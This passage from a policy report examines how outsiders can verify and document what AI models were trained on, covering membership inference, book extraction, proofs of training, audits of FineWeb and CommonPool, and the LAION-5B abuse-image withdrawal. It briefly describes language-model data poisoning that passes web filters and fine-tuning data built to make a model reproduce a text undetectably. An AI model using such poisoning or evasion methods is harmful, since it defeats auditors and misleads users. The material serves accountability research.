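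But the newspaper also needs comparable articles that the developer certainly did not use. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that writers and publishers rarely hold any back for this purpose. Even randomly chosen posts from one author's blog can differ enough from the rest to mislead the test. The paper instead uses another model to write imitations for comparison.

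Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried that method and two others on 25 models. They usually tested whether a model had trained on a particular benchmark, a set of test questions for AI. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 trials, or 60%.

Their first group of trials shows why the comparison texts matter so much. They gave each method about 2,000 documents from collections that the models either had or had not trained on. The method that used real unseen texts for comparison was right in 28 of 32 trials. The method that used imitations was right in only 12, because the program that wrote them had too little text to learn from. The third method tests whether a model predicts a text better after reading other examples from the same collection, since examples help less if the model has already trained on the material. It classified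 every collection as training data, so it was right in exactly half the trials.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. To measure how often a test wrongly indicates that a developer used a text, someone would have to retrain the model without that text and see how it behaves. Outsiders can't do that for a commercial model because they have neither the corpus nor the money. Comparing a published article with unpublished drafts is also unreliable, because other websites quote and discuss the article once it is published, so a model may learn about it without training on the article itself.

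One proposal is for publishers to put detectable markers in their text before releasing it. A newspaper could include a random nine-digit number in each article and later rank that number among all one billion possibilities by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model had never trained on the article, the number would have only a 1 in 100 million chance of ranking in the top ten. This calculation requires no knowledge of the rest of the training data.

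A planted number could also help find undeclared sources, because a website that blocks crawlers could include one and then check models for it. The number would not show how the text reached the model, however, since the developer might have got the page from someone who had copied it. Developers could also delete planted numbers when they clean their data. If a number appears only once, a model may barely learn it, as most of Banaei and colleagues' single insertions suggest.

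### Near-duplicates

Copies cause a more general problem. News agencies sell the same story to many newspapers, and each may change the headline or cut a paragraph. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, studied 200 groups of such stories. They fine-tuned many versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, randomly including or leaving out one version of each story, with and without its near-copies.

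The researchers set the threshold in the usual way, so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of stories when the model had been trained on neither the story nor a near-copy. When the model had been trained on near-copies but not the story itself, the test wrongly flagged 99.70% of stories. Removing the closest copies from the corpus did not fix this, because the less similar versions that remained still caused errors more than 90% of the time. Fine-tuning left much stronger traces here than a single training pass did in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, so the error rate may well be lower for the first stage of training.

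The test was still very good at detecting that a model had been trained on some version of a story. That might be enough for a news agency that owns every version. The test is much less useful to an inspector with a list of declared sources, because the same story could have come from a licensed archive, a newspaper's website or a site that copied it without permission.

### Getting the model to reproduce a text

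The text itself is more convincing evidence. In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the start of a passage and sees whether it produces the rest word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, took 50 tokens as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50.

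That probability is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 tokens only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least one in 1,000. By this measure, most of the 14 models they tested had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and it could write out the Harry Potter book almost perfectly from the first few words.

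Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial chatbots in *Extracting books from production language models* and found that two would also produce most of the same Harry Potter book when simply asked.

Extracting a long text from a model is strong evidence that the text was in the corpus in some form, but failing to extract it is very weak evidence that it was absent, since models train on far more than they memorise. An inspector can't confirm a negative result with membership inference either, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the texts that extraction and membership inference could detect.

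A model's ability to complete a short passage word for word doesn't prove that the passage was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model and collected 50-token passages from the corpus that the model could complete word for word. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the passages had survived in the corpus as near-copies or fragments, while others followed a pattern, such as counting, that any good model could continue.

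The researchers also showed that this could be done on purpose, by building fine-tuning datasets that taught a model to reproduce a chosen text even though the data contained no long run of words from it. A developer that did the same could search its corpus for the text and truthfully report no match. A right to ask whether a work is in the corpus would therefore need a rule on what counts as a match, covering altered copies and copies split into pieces as well as exact ones.

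### Checking the training run

An inspector who gets the full corpus still has to know that the developer used that corpus and no other. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on a privately scraped collection and then on the approved data. The finished model would pass any test of whether it was trained on the approved data.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose checking the training process itself, roughly as follows:

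1. The developer computes a hash of every item in the corpus and combines the hashes, together with a random number, into a single seed. The seed determines the model's starting numbers and the order in which it sees the data.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints.
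4. The verifier runs quick tests on every segment between checkpoints.
5. The verifier repeats the training for selected segments and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. They never match exactly, because of small variations in the hardware, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

The seed makes it hard to fake a training history afterwards. Any change to the corpus would change the seed, which sets the starting point and the order of all the data. The developer would then need a series of checkpoints that fits the new order, and the only known way to produce one is to do the training.

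The quick tests use the fact that a model's memorization of a text is strongest just after training on it. If the developer's account is true, each checkpoint should do especially well on the segment of data used just before it was saved. Choi and colleagues detected this pattern using only 1% of the data. They also simulated a developer that joined the start of one training run to the end of another to hide the data used in between. The model's parameters jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data.

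This method gets closer to answering the harder question of whether any data was left undeclared. If training on the declared data reproduces each checkpoint from the one before, from the random start to the finished model, there is little room for undeclared data. The inspector can then search the declared corpus for hidden sources, which is a large but finite job.

The quick tests add only about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training, not counting the repeated training. The verifier also needs similar hardware and access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer might hand over only hashes and keep the full data on a secure computer that both sides trust, but they leave the details to others.

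Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can specify that data in advance. Reinforcement learning is now an important part of training most assistants. They also admit that the method could miss small additions to the training data, so it can't yet detect planted text or the use of a few copyrighted works.

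### How many segments to check

Repeating the whole training run would double its cost, so a verifier would choose segments at random. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. The table shows how quickly this chance falls when fewer segments are false.

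| Share of false segments | Chance of finding one with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

If a run has 10,000 equal segments, 300 checks would take about 3% as much compute as the original training. That is a reasonable amount for catching a developer that used a large undeclared source throughout the run, but the checks would do little to detect planted text. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, less than Choi and colleagues' model processed in a single training step. They could all be in one of the 10,000 segments, and 300 random checks would probably miss that segment.

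The calculation assumes that the verifier always recognises a false segment. If the verifier recognises one only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%. The verifier must also choose the segments after the developer has committed to the hashes and checkpoints. Otherwise, the developer could prepare clean records for just those segments.

An auditor could draw 300 documents at random from the corpus and try to trace each one to a source on the developer's list. If 1% of the corpus came from an undeclared source, the sample would very probably include at least one document from it. This costs far less than repeating any training, but it works only if the developer's records show where each document came from.

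### Proofs that keep the data secret

A developer may not want to show a verifier any of its data. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove they did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. In principle, a developer could publish a hash of its corpus and use such a proof to show that training on that corpus produced its model.

Choi and colleagues dismissed cryptographic methods of this kind in 2023 as impractically slow. *Zero-knowledge proofs of training for deep neural networks*, by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, described a faster system the following year. It took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The stage of training that Banaei and colleagues repeated had 23,852 steps. At 15 minutes each, the proof would take more than eight months, and their model is about a hundred times larger than the image model. Cryptographers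 keep improving these systems, but the largest commercial models are much larger still.

Secure hardware is far quicker. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip then uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement identifying the program it ran. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer could accept the statement as evidence that the training program used files with particular hashes.

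The main weakness of secure hardware is physical access. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, which they could use to forge the signed statements. Because the developer or its cloud provider owns the machines, secure hardware protects an inspector from a dishonest developer less well than it protects a customer's data from a remote hacker.

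Neither method can establish that the developer has described its data correctly. A proof might show that a company trained on a file with a certain hash, but someone would still have to open the file to find out whether it contained pirated novels. The file might also contain text generated by another model whose training data is undisclosed.

### Courts, insiders and auditors

Courts have obtained more access to training data than regulators have. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In the copyright cases, discovery has included the secure inspections described earlier, which come close to the highest level of access in Shen and colleagues' scheme.

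Inspecting training data is slow. Lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers said in November 2024 that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data. OpenAI then erased some of their results, apparently by accident. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical training might search only for exact phrases and miss paraphrases, translations and text with small errors.

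A developer's internal records can reveal more than the training corpus. In a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, the judge found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. No test of the model could have shown where those copies came from. Authors suing Meta obtained internal messages in which employees discussed downloading books from a pirate library. Records like these can reveal a source that nobody had thought to test for.

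Legal discovery has serious limits as a general check. Somebody has to sue first, which usually requires some evidence. The lawyers look for their clients' works, not for leaked medical records or planted text. Confidentiality orders keep many of the findings secret, and a settlement can end the search before anyone publishes the rest.

Employees may already know what a statement about training data omits. Suchir Balaji, who had helped OpenAI gather web data, told *The New York Times* in October 2024 that he believed the company's use of that data broke copyright law. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints from data workers and vendors will sometimes be the only way to discover false statements about pay or consent. The AI Office opened a confidential online channel for insiders in November 2025. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but an incomplete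 list of sources would rarely qualify as such a danger.

An independent auditor could check much more than an outsider, without waiting for a lawsuit. The auditor could confirm that the files match their hashes, trace randomly chosen documents to their sources, and compare the developer's list with its crawler logs, licences and storage bills. The auditor would also ask about any payment to a data vendor missing from the list. These are ordinary auditing methods, and most cost much less than repeating the training.

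In line with the explanatory text of the AI Act, the AI Office has said that it will not check training data work by work for copyright compliance. That is sensible, since a corpus may contain billions of protected works. The office could still trace a few hundred randomly chosen documents to see whether a developer's list of sources is complete, without deciding whether the developer had the right to use any of them.

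## Whether a web-scraped corpus can be documented to this standard

An auditor who traces documents to their sources needs the developer's description of the corpus for comparison. The most direct way to find out whether anyone could write a good description is to fill in the sixteen sections of a safety data sheet for a real web-scraped corpus.

FineWeb is a good test case because its makers kept good records and published them. Hugging Face released this collection of English web pages in April 2024 for training language models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) explains how the team built it. They extracted the main text of each page from 96 Common Crawl releases, then dropped adult sites, pages in other languages and obvious junk, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies within each crawl cut this to 20 trillion, and further rules about punctuation,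 short lines and repeated lines cut it to 15 trillion. The code is public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the process.

Each page also has its own record. The example in the *FineWeb Datasheet*, for a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée recipe, includes the page's address on a British recipe site, the label of the crawl, the time to the second when Common Crawl fetched the page, and the location of the original file. This is more detail about origin than a chemical supplier has to give, since it doesn't have to state where it bought an ingredient. But the record doesn't show who wrote the recipe, on what terms, or whether the site copied it from somewhere else.

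### A data sheet for FineWeb

The table uses version 1.4.0 of Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset, as the accompanying web page describes it. "Known" means Hugging Face has published the information. "Measurable" means a computer could produce it at the cost given, and "estimable" means nobody can do better than a sample or an informed guess.

| Section | Entry for FineWeb | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | FineWeb 1.4.0, from Hugging Face, for research on training language models with public data; no emergency number | Known |
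| 2. Hazard identification | Contains toxic text and personal details; may contain planted text | Presence of the first two known; amounts only estimable |
| 3. Composition | 110 Common Crawl releases from 2013 to June 2025; about 18.3 trillion tokens; an address for every page | Known; each website's share measurable in one pass through 50 terabytes |
| 4. First-aid measures | A removal form for people who find their own details | Known |
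| 5. Fire-fighting measures | None | No meaning |
| 6. Accidental release measures | None, because the data is already public | No meaning for this corpus |
| 7. Handling and storage | Add computer code and better-formatted sources such as Wikipedia; expect the same page in several crawls | Known |
| 8. Exposure controls | Email and public IP addresses replaced, phone numbers left in; no exposure limits exist | Controls known; what they missed only estimable |
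| 9. Physical and chemical properties | Language, size of each crawl, page lengths, repeated passages | Mostly known; a full search index would take about 50 machine-days |
| 10. Stability and reactivity | Overlap with other datasets made from the same crawls | Exact overlap measurable by comparing hashes; effect on a model only estimable |
| 11. Toxicological information | Words associated with gender, religion and age; no tests of harm | One classifier's scores measurable for about 6,000 GPU-hours; harm only estimable |
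| 12. Ecological information | About 80,000 GPU-hours for test models | Computing time known; emissions only estimable |
| 13. Disposal considerations | Delete the files | Known for one copy; the number of other copies only estimable |
| 14. Transport information | None | No meaning |
| 15. Regulatory information | An open licence for the collection, subject to Common Crawl's terms; no licences for individual pages | Known for the collection; only estimable for the pages |
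| 16. Other information | Revised on 11 July 2025, with a list of earlier changes | Known |

Only three sections don't apply to a web-scraped corpus such as FineWeb, and one of those, the section on spills, would apply to some other corpora. FineWeb needs no plan for a leak because anyone may download it, but a developer that trained on hospital records would need one.

A company that can afford to train a large model can index a web-scraped corpus at modest cost. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search index for FineWeb's December 2024 crawl. Indexing the 363 gigabytes took 8.6 hours with eight processors and less than 4 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, one such machine could index all of FineWeb in about 50 days, and 50 machines could do it in a day, plus the time to merge the results. The index would fill more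 than 80 terabytes. A novelist with access to such an index could search it for her own sentences. When the team indexed 1.5 terabytes of text in French, German, Italian and Swiss German, every search took less than two seconds.

The estimate for classifier scores comes from Penedo and colleagues, who used 6,000 hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips to rate all 15 trillion tokens for educational value. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, that is $18,000. A classifier of similar size that looked for medical records or racial abuse should cost about the same to run, though somebody would have to build and test it first.

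Even these records contain a mistake. Hugging Face's table of crawl sizes lists October 2021 twice, and the total of 18.5 trillion tokens counts both rows. Without the duplicate, the total is about 18.3 trillion. The error is harmless, and readers can find it because Hugging Face published a figure for every crawl. If OpenAI made the same mistake, nobody could detect it from a ticked box for "over 10 trillion tokens".

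The handling advice in section 7 also depends on how Hugging Face removed duplicates, which a list of sources would omit. It removed near-copies within each crawl but not between crawls, because models did worse when trained on a version with both removed. In one trial, keeping a single copy of each web address removed 71.5% of the text. A page with somebody's phone number could therefore appear in FineWeb dozens of times, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorise the number.

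FineWeb's sheet is more detailed than a chemical sheet about composition but less detailed about hazards. The composition entry lets readers trace every page to its source, but the hazard entry has no quantities. Hugging Face says only that a "significant number of documents" could be toxic or harmful. Its evidence about trained models consists mainly of scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which don't show whether a model repeats private details or treats people unfairly.

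### What audits of web corpora have found

Auditors have tried to fill in the hazard section for other corpora. Outsiders wrote some of the first proper documentation for C4, two years after its creation. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined where C4's pages came from, what they contained and what the filters had removed. They found a surprising amount of text from patents and US military websites, along with machine-translated pages and test questions that researchers use to evaluate models. The forbidden-word filter had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

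That last finding later influenced Hugging Face, which chose not to use toxicity classifiers on FineWeb because they tend to discard particular dialects and mislabel text about some social groups. The choice probably left more abusive text in the corpus, which is a reason to measure how much it contains.

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes, using a search index and one machine with 224 processors. About half the documents in two of the corpora, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. The largest corpus, mC4-en, contained an estimated 4 billion phone numbers and 201 million email addresses. No website accounted for as much as 0.05% of the pages in C4, whereas a single online shopping service supplied about 6% of the captions in LAION-2B-en.

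They also checked 100 matches of each type by hand to measure how often their searches were right. A phone-number pattern that was correct 92% of the time in C4 was correct 66% of the time in mC4-en and 7% of the time in LAION-2B-en, which is full of product codes and other strings of digits. An auditor therefore can't apply one corpus's error rate to another. Toxicity was even harder to measure. Depending on the corpus, the estimated share of toxic documents ranged from 1% to 16.5% with a classifier and from 0.01% to 16.6% with a method based on a list of toxic terms.

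In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, traced more than 1,800 datasets, mostly for fine-tuning, back to their creators and compared the original licence terms with those listed on popular hosting sites. It reported that the sites' licence information had omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. People had lost or garbled the original terms as they copied and combined the data.

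In 2024 the same group checked about 14,000 web domains behind C4 and two similar corpora. Within a year, owners had used robots.txt to close off about 5% of C4's text completely, and terms of service restricted the crawling of about 45%. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of image datasets, cites this work as evidence that website owners are increasingly refusing to let AI developers use their pages. An entry for permission therefore needs a date, because a page that anyone could crawl in 2019 may since have been restricted.

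### The CommonPool audit

The most detailed recent audit is *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), which investigates how much sensitive data is in CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions compiled from Common Crawl in 2023. CommonPool's makers had written in its datasheet that it was "highly likely" to contain such data.

Researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of a web-scraped dataset, or 12.8 million entries. One program read text in the images, another flagged possible names and identity numbers, and people then checked the flagged material. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and a photograph of an unconscious child in hospital, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption.

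For CVs, the team counted more carefully:

1. A search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" found 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 images were still available.
2. After removing anything illegible or obviously fake, 805 were left.
3. The researchers confirmed that 168 belonged to real people, by finding an online profile or news article that matched at least three details, such as a job title and a university.

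Each image in the sample represents about 1,000 in the full dataset. Allowing for sampling error, Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such CVs. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some documents and the count excluded people without a public profile. The original datasheet warned of the hazard, but the audit estimated its size, giving people a figure they could act on.

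CommonPool consists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. The audit also found that 21.4% of the downloads failed by April 2025. Two companies that use the same version of CommonPool a year apart will train on different images, so a data sheet for the list of addresses can't fully describe either company's corpus. Chemical suppliers don't have this problem, and FineWeb avoids it by distributing the text itself.

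### What automated checks miss

All these audits rely on software to find hazards, and the software makes mistakes. Some can be calculated in advance. To find near-copies, Hugging Face computes 112 short codes for each page, in 14 groups of 8, and treats two pages as copies if every code in at least one group matches. If a share *s* of the pages' five-word phrases is the same, the probability of a match is

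1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The filter catches 77% of page pairs that are 75% alike, so it misses nearly a quarter of them. Hugging Face accepted that miss rate to reduce computing.

Developers can learn the error rate of a program that detects faces or abuse only by testing it on examples, and the rate may differ on other data. CommonPool's makers blurred people's faces using a detector that found 90.53% of faces in their tests. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 100 million images still contain an unblurred human face. The detector had marked faces in only 119 of 139 images that showed a face and came with a full name and a reference to the person's religion, race or sexual orientation.

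Other material gets through filters because it looks normal. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. FineWeb's filters let through 3.0% of the maze pages in Common Crawl's archives. A search of two FineWeb crawls, with more than 443 million documents, found one maze page. One page of nonsense does no damage, but the researchers also report that text from published poisoning attacks passes the filters almost as often as clean text of the same kind. Filters that judge punctuation and repetition can't detect false claims in a well-written page.

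The number of classification errors grows with the size of the corpus. If those two crawls are typical, FineWeb's 110 crawls contain about 24 billion documents. Suppose one in 100,000 includes a leaked medical record, and a very good classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other documents.

| | Documents |
|---|---|
| Leaked records in the corpus | 240,000 |
| Found by the classifier | 228,000 |
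| Missed | 12,000 |
| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | About 24 million |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would contain a leaked record. A person who spent 30 seconds on each one would need about 200,000 hours, or 100 working years, to find those that do. Deleting every flagged document would take much less work and remove only 0.1% of the corpus. But the deletions would fall unevenly, probably removing a great deal of ordinary medical writing, and 12,000 leaked records would still be in the data.

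Estimating the total is far easier than listing every case. A reviewer who read 10,000 flagged documents, picked at random, would find about 94 real records. This would take about two weeks and give an estimate of how many records the classifier caught, accurate to within roughly 20%. Estimating how many it missed would require a separate test on documents known to contain records. A data sheet could accurately include the entry "about 200,000 leaked medical records, plus an unknown number that our classifier does not recognise". That would be unusual in a chemical supplier's data sheet, but it is more useful than "may contain personal information".

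Altemir Marinas and colleagues object that sampling can miss rare clusters of harmful text. They cite the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread propaganda. The search index is better for finding a particular network like that, if someone already knows what to look for.

### Documentation debt

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned in 2021 of "documentation debt", which means having datasets that are undocumented and have become too big to document afterwards. A developer who skips the records saves effort but leaves later users to make up for it, often with much more work.

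*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), by Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent, documents BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that researchers gathered in 2015 and that Google and OpenAI used to train early language models. Bandy and Vincent answered all the standard datasheet questions six years after the collection was created. Researchers had described BookCorpus as 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were unique. Romance fiction was overrepresented, a few authors had written a large part of the collection, and copying some of the books had probably violated their copyright terms.

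Some questions about BookCorpus could no longer be answered well. Bandy and Vincent got the files from the original makers' website but couldn't establish whether they were a particular version of the dataset, when that version was created, or whether Google had trained on the same one. The files matched many of the published statistics, so any differences were probably small. Bandy and Vincent also called much of their own analysis surface-level and said the dataset still needed more documentation.

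Anyone can count a corpus's duplicate books years later, but its version number and download date may be impossible to recover if nobody wrote them down at the time, which takes almost no effort. The same is true of a licence that a website has since replaced. FineWeb is more than 10,000 times the size of BookCorpus, yet it has fewer gaps of this kind because Common Crawl automatically recorded the address and time of each page and Hugging Face kept the records.

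### Corpora with full records

Several groups have trained models on corpora that outsiders can inspect. They disagree about how much data to exclude to stay within the law, as the table shows.

| Corpus | Size | Largest model | What its makers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative | 15 trillion tokens | 70 billion parameters | Pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by early 2025, even where older crawls contained them |
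| Dolma 3, for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 | About 9 trillion tokens, of which it used about 6 trillion | 32 billion | Secrecy, but not copyrighted web pages |
| Common Corpus, from Pleias | About 2 trillion tokens | 3 billion | Nearly everything in copyright without an open licence |
| Common Pile, from EleutherAI and others | 8 terabytes of text | 7 billion | Nearly everything in copyright without an open licence |

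EleutherAI's earlier corpus, the Pile, included the pirated books in Books3. Its newer corpus, the Common Pile, uses only openly licensed text, which excludes most recent novels, newspapers and websites. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed only about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were already two years old or more. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Common Corpus as "purportedly" free of copyrighted works, a reasonable caution because a licence notice on a web page may be wrong.

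Apertus is better evidence that a large corpus can be documented. Its corpus is as big as the original FineWeb and covers more than 1,000 languages. Its makers reported that the model matched or beat comparable open models on multilingual tests. They didn't limit the corpus to openly licensed text, so they kept most of the web.

The counter-argument is that none of these models competes with the best commercial ones. Baguettotron and Monad, which share the top grades in the AI Accountability Lab's table, have 321 million and 56 million parameters, and Pleias trained them on synthetic text it had generated itself. A corpus is much easier to describe when one company generated all of it for one purpose. The largest developers also use licensed and private data. They can't publish users' conversations, and a contract with a newspaper may forbid them to reveal its terms. They also change their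 data from one model to the next, whereas each version of FineWeb is fixed.

These are good reasons not to publish a whole corpus, but much weaker reasons not to keep full records or publish a sheet that describes the private parts in general terms. A contract with a newspaper is itself a record of provenance, and usually a far better one than exists for a web page. For its Nemotron 3 models, NVIDIA releases the data it has the right to redistribute and describes the rest.

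The gap in ability between commercial models and those trained on the Common Pile doesn't show that record-keeping makes models worse. Commercial developers have far more computing power, more staff and more elaborate later stages of training. The Common Pile's makers had less data to use because they required open licences, not because they documented it. But nobody has yet trained one of the most capable models with fully public records, so the legal risk and loss of secrecy might be too much for a company that tried.

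### Unknown, costly or withheld

When a developer leaves a line of a data sheet blank, the reason matters, because each calls for a different rule.

Nobody can establish some facts about a web corpus. Hong and colleagues tried to date the 168 CVs with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found records for only 70. Many of the CVs were on image-hosting sites, so the researchers often couldn't tell whether the job-seeker or a stranger had posted them. Nobody can reliably tell which web pages a language model wrote, either, or whether FineWeb's 24 billion documents include 250 planted ones. A law that demanded firm answers to these questions would mostly produce false answers. OSHA's rule for unknown toxicity is a better precedent, since it requires the supplier to state what share of the mixture nobody has tested.

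Other facts can be measured but are expensive to collect. These include each website's share of the corpus, the number of duplicates and a rough count of phone numbers. For FineWeb, measuring them takes weeks of machine time and some tens of thousands of dollars. University researchers have had to use small samples. Altemir Marinas and colleagues mention a 2021 study that examined only 1% of one Common Crawl release, about 81 gigabytes, because of hardware constraints. It still found hate speech on between 2% and 6% of pages, depending on the method. A company that spends many millions of dollars on training can hardly claim to lack the resources, although a small firm could if it had to assess a borrowed corpus from scratch. The chemical rules address this problem by letting a company that blends chemicals rely on its supplier's safety data sheet.

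The rest is information that the developer has but doesn't share. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the Allen Institute's first open corpus, reviews in an appendix what other developers had disclosed. Meta had reported leaving certain websites out of Llama 2's data because they contained a lot of personal information, but it hadn't named them. The Dolma team wrote that they knew "next to nothing" about Claude's data. Even Hugging Face, which removed some domains from FineWeb in January 2025 after receiving a legal notice, doesn't name them in its list of changes.

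Open Future argues that all the major developers train on much the same public web text, and suspects that the lists of top domains they withhold from their summaries would be almost identical. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, also finds that most developers use a web crawl that overlaps with Common Crawl. If that is right, a developer reveals little to its competitors by naming its main web sources.

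## Correcting a sheet and recalling a dataset

Even a developer that publishes everything it knows about its data may later learn that the data contains something dangerous. A chemical supplier that learns significant new information about a chemical's hazards, or about ways to protect against them, must add it to the safety data sheet within three months. OSHA quotes this rule in its 2004 review, and J. J. Keller's compliance guide *Safety data sheets (SDSs)* gives the same deadline for current sheets. American suppliers must send the new version with the next shipment to a customer, so a customer who never reorders may not get it. European suppliers must also send it to everyone they supplied in the previous 12 months.

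Makers of consumer goods have much less time. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, they must "immediately inform" the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) of any defect that could create a substantial hazard. The CPSC gives them 24 hours after getting reportable information and advises, "when in doubt, report". The first report identifies the product and its maker and describes the defect, as far as the company knows. The company may then have to recall the product and offer a repair, replacement or refund. Where practicable, children's products must also carry a permanent mark showing the maker, the place and date of production, and the batch, so that the company can recall one bad batch and leave the rest on sale.

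### How researchers found abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published LAION-5B, a collection of links to captioned pictures, in 2022. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a LAION engineer who wrote in 2021 that the group had tried to remove child abuse images from its data but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face. Seven months later, an engineer replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway. Under a rule like the CPSC's, that complaint might have been enough to start an investigation.

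David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online harms, started one in September 2023 after another tip from outside. His team could not legally look at the images. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, therefore relied on automatic matching and on organisations that are allowed to view such material. He described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

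1. The team took links that LAION's own classifier had rated as probably explicit and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with known abuse images. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which, unlike ordinary hashes, change little when somebody resizes a picture.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection looked at the matches and rejected any mistakes.
3. The team searched the dataset for pictures similar to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
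4. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety non-profit, scored pictures that PhotoDNA did not recognise, and the Canadian centre checked those with the highest scores.
5. The team compared the ordinary hashes in LAION's files with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse images.

PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to start with the most suspicious ones.

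The team found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so some models may have trained on images that nobody can now examine. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

### The withdrawal and the cleaned edition

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION (2023) said that, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it regarded the abuse images as data that European privacy law requires people to delete immediately. It also urged everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect links.

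LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from journalists only a day before the report, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because security researchers normally warn the maker of a flawed program privately before they publish. A duty to correct a dataset also works better if outsiders have somewhere to send a warning and get a prompt answer.

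Cleaning the dataset was harder than withdrawing it. No central authority hosts the data in an open dataset like this one, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Many people had copies of the old edition, so if LAION had deleted only the illegal links, any of them could have compared the two editions to get a list of links to abuse images.

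LAION removed about 65 million entries, which it selected using its classifier and a list of suspicious keywords. Only about one in 29,000 of these was a suspected link to an abuse image, so people with old copies could delete whatever was missing from the new edition without learning which entries were illegal. A stricter edition left out 176 million entries.

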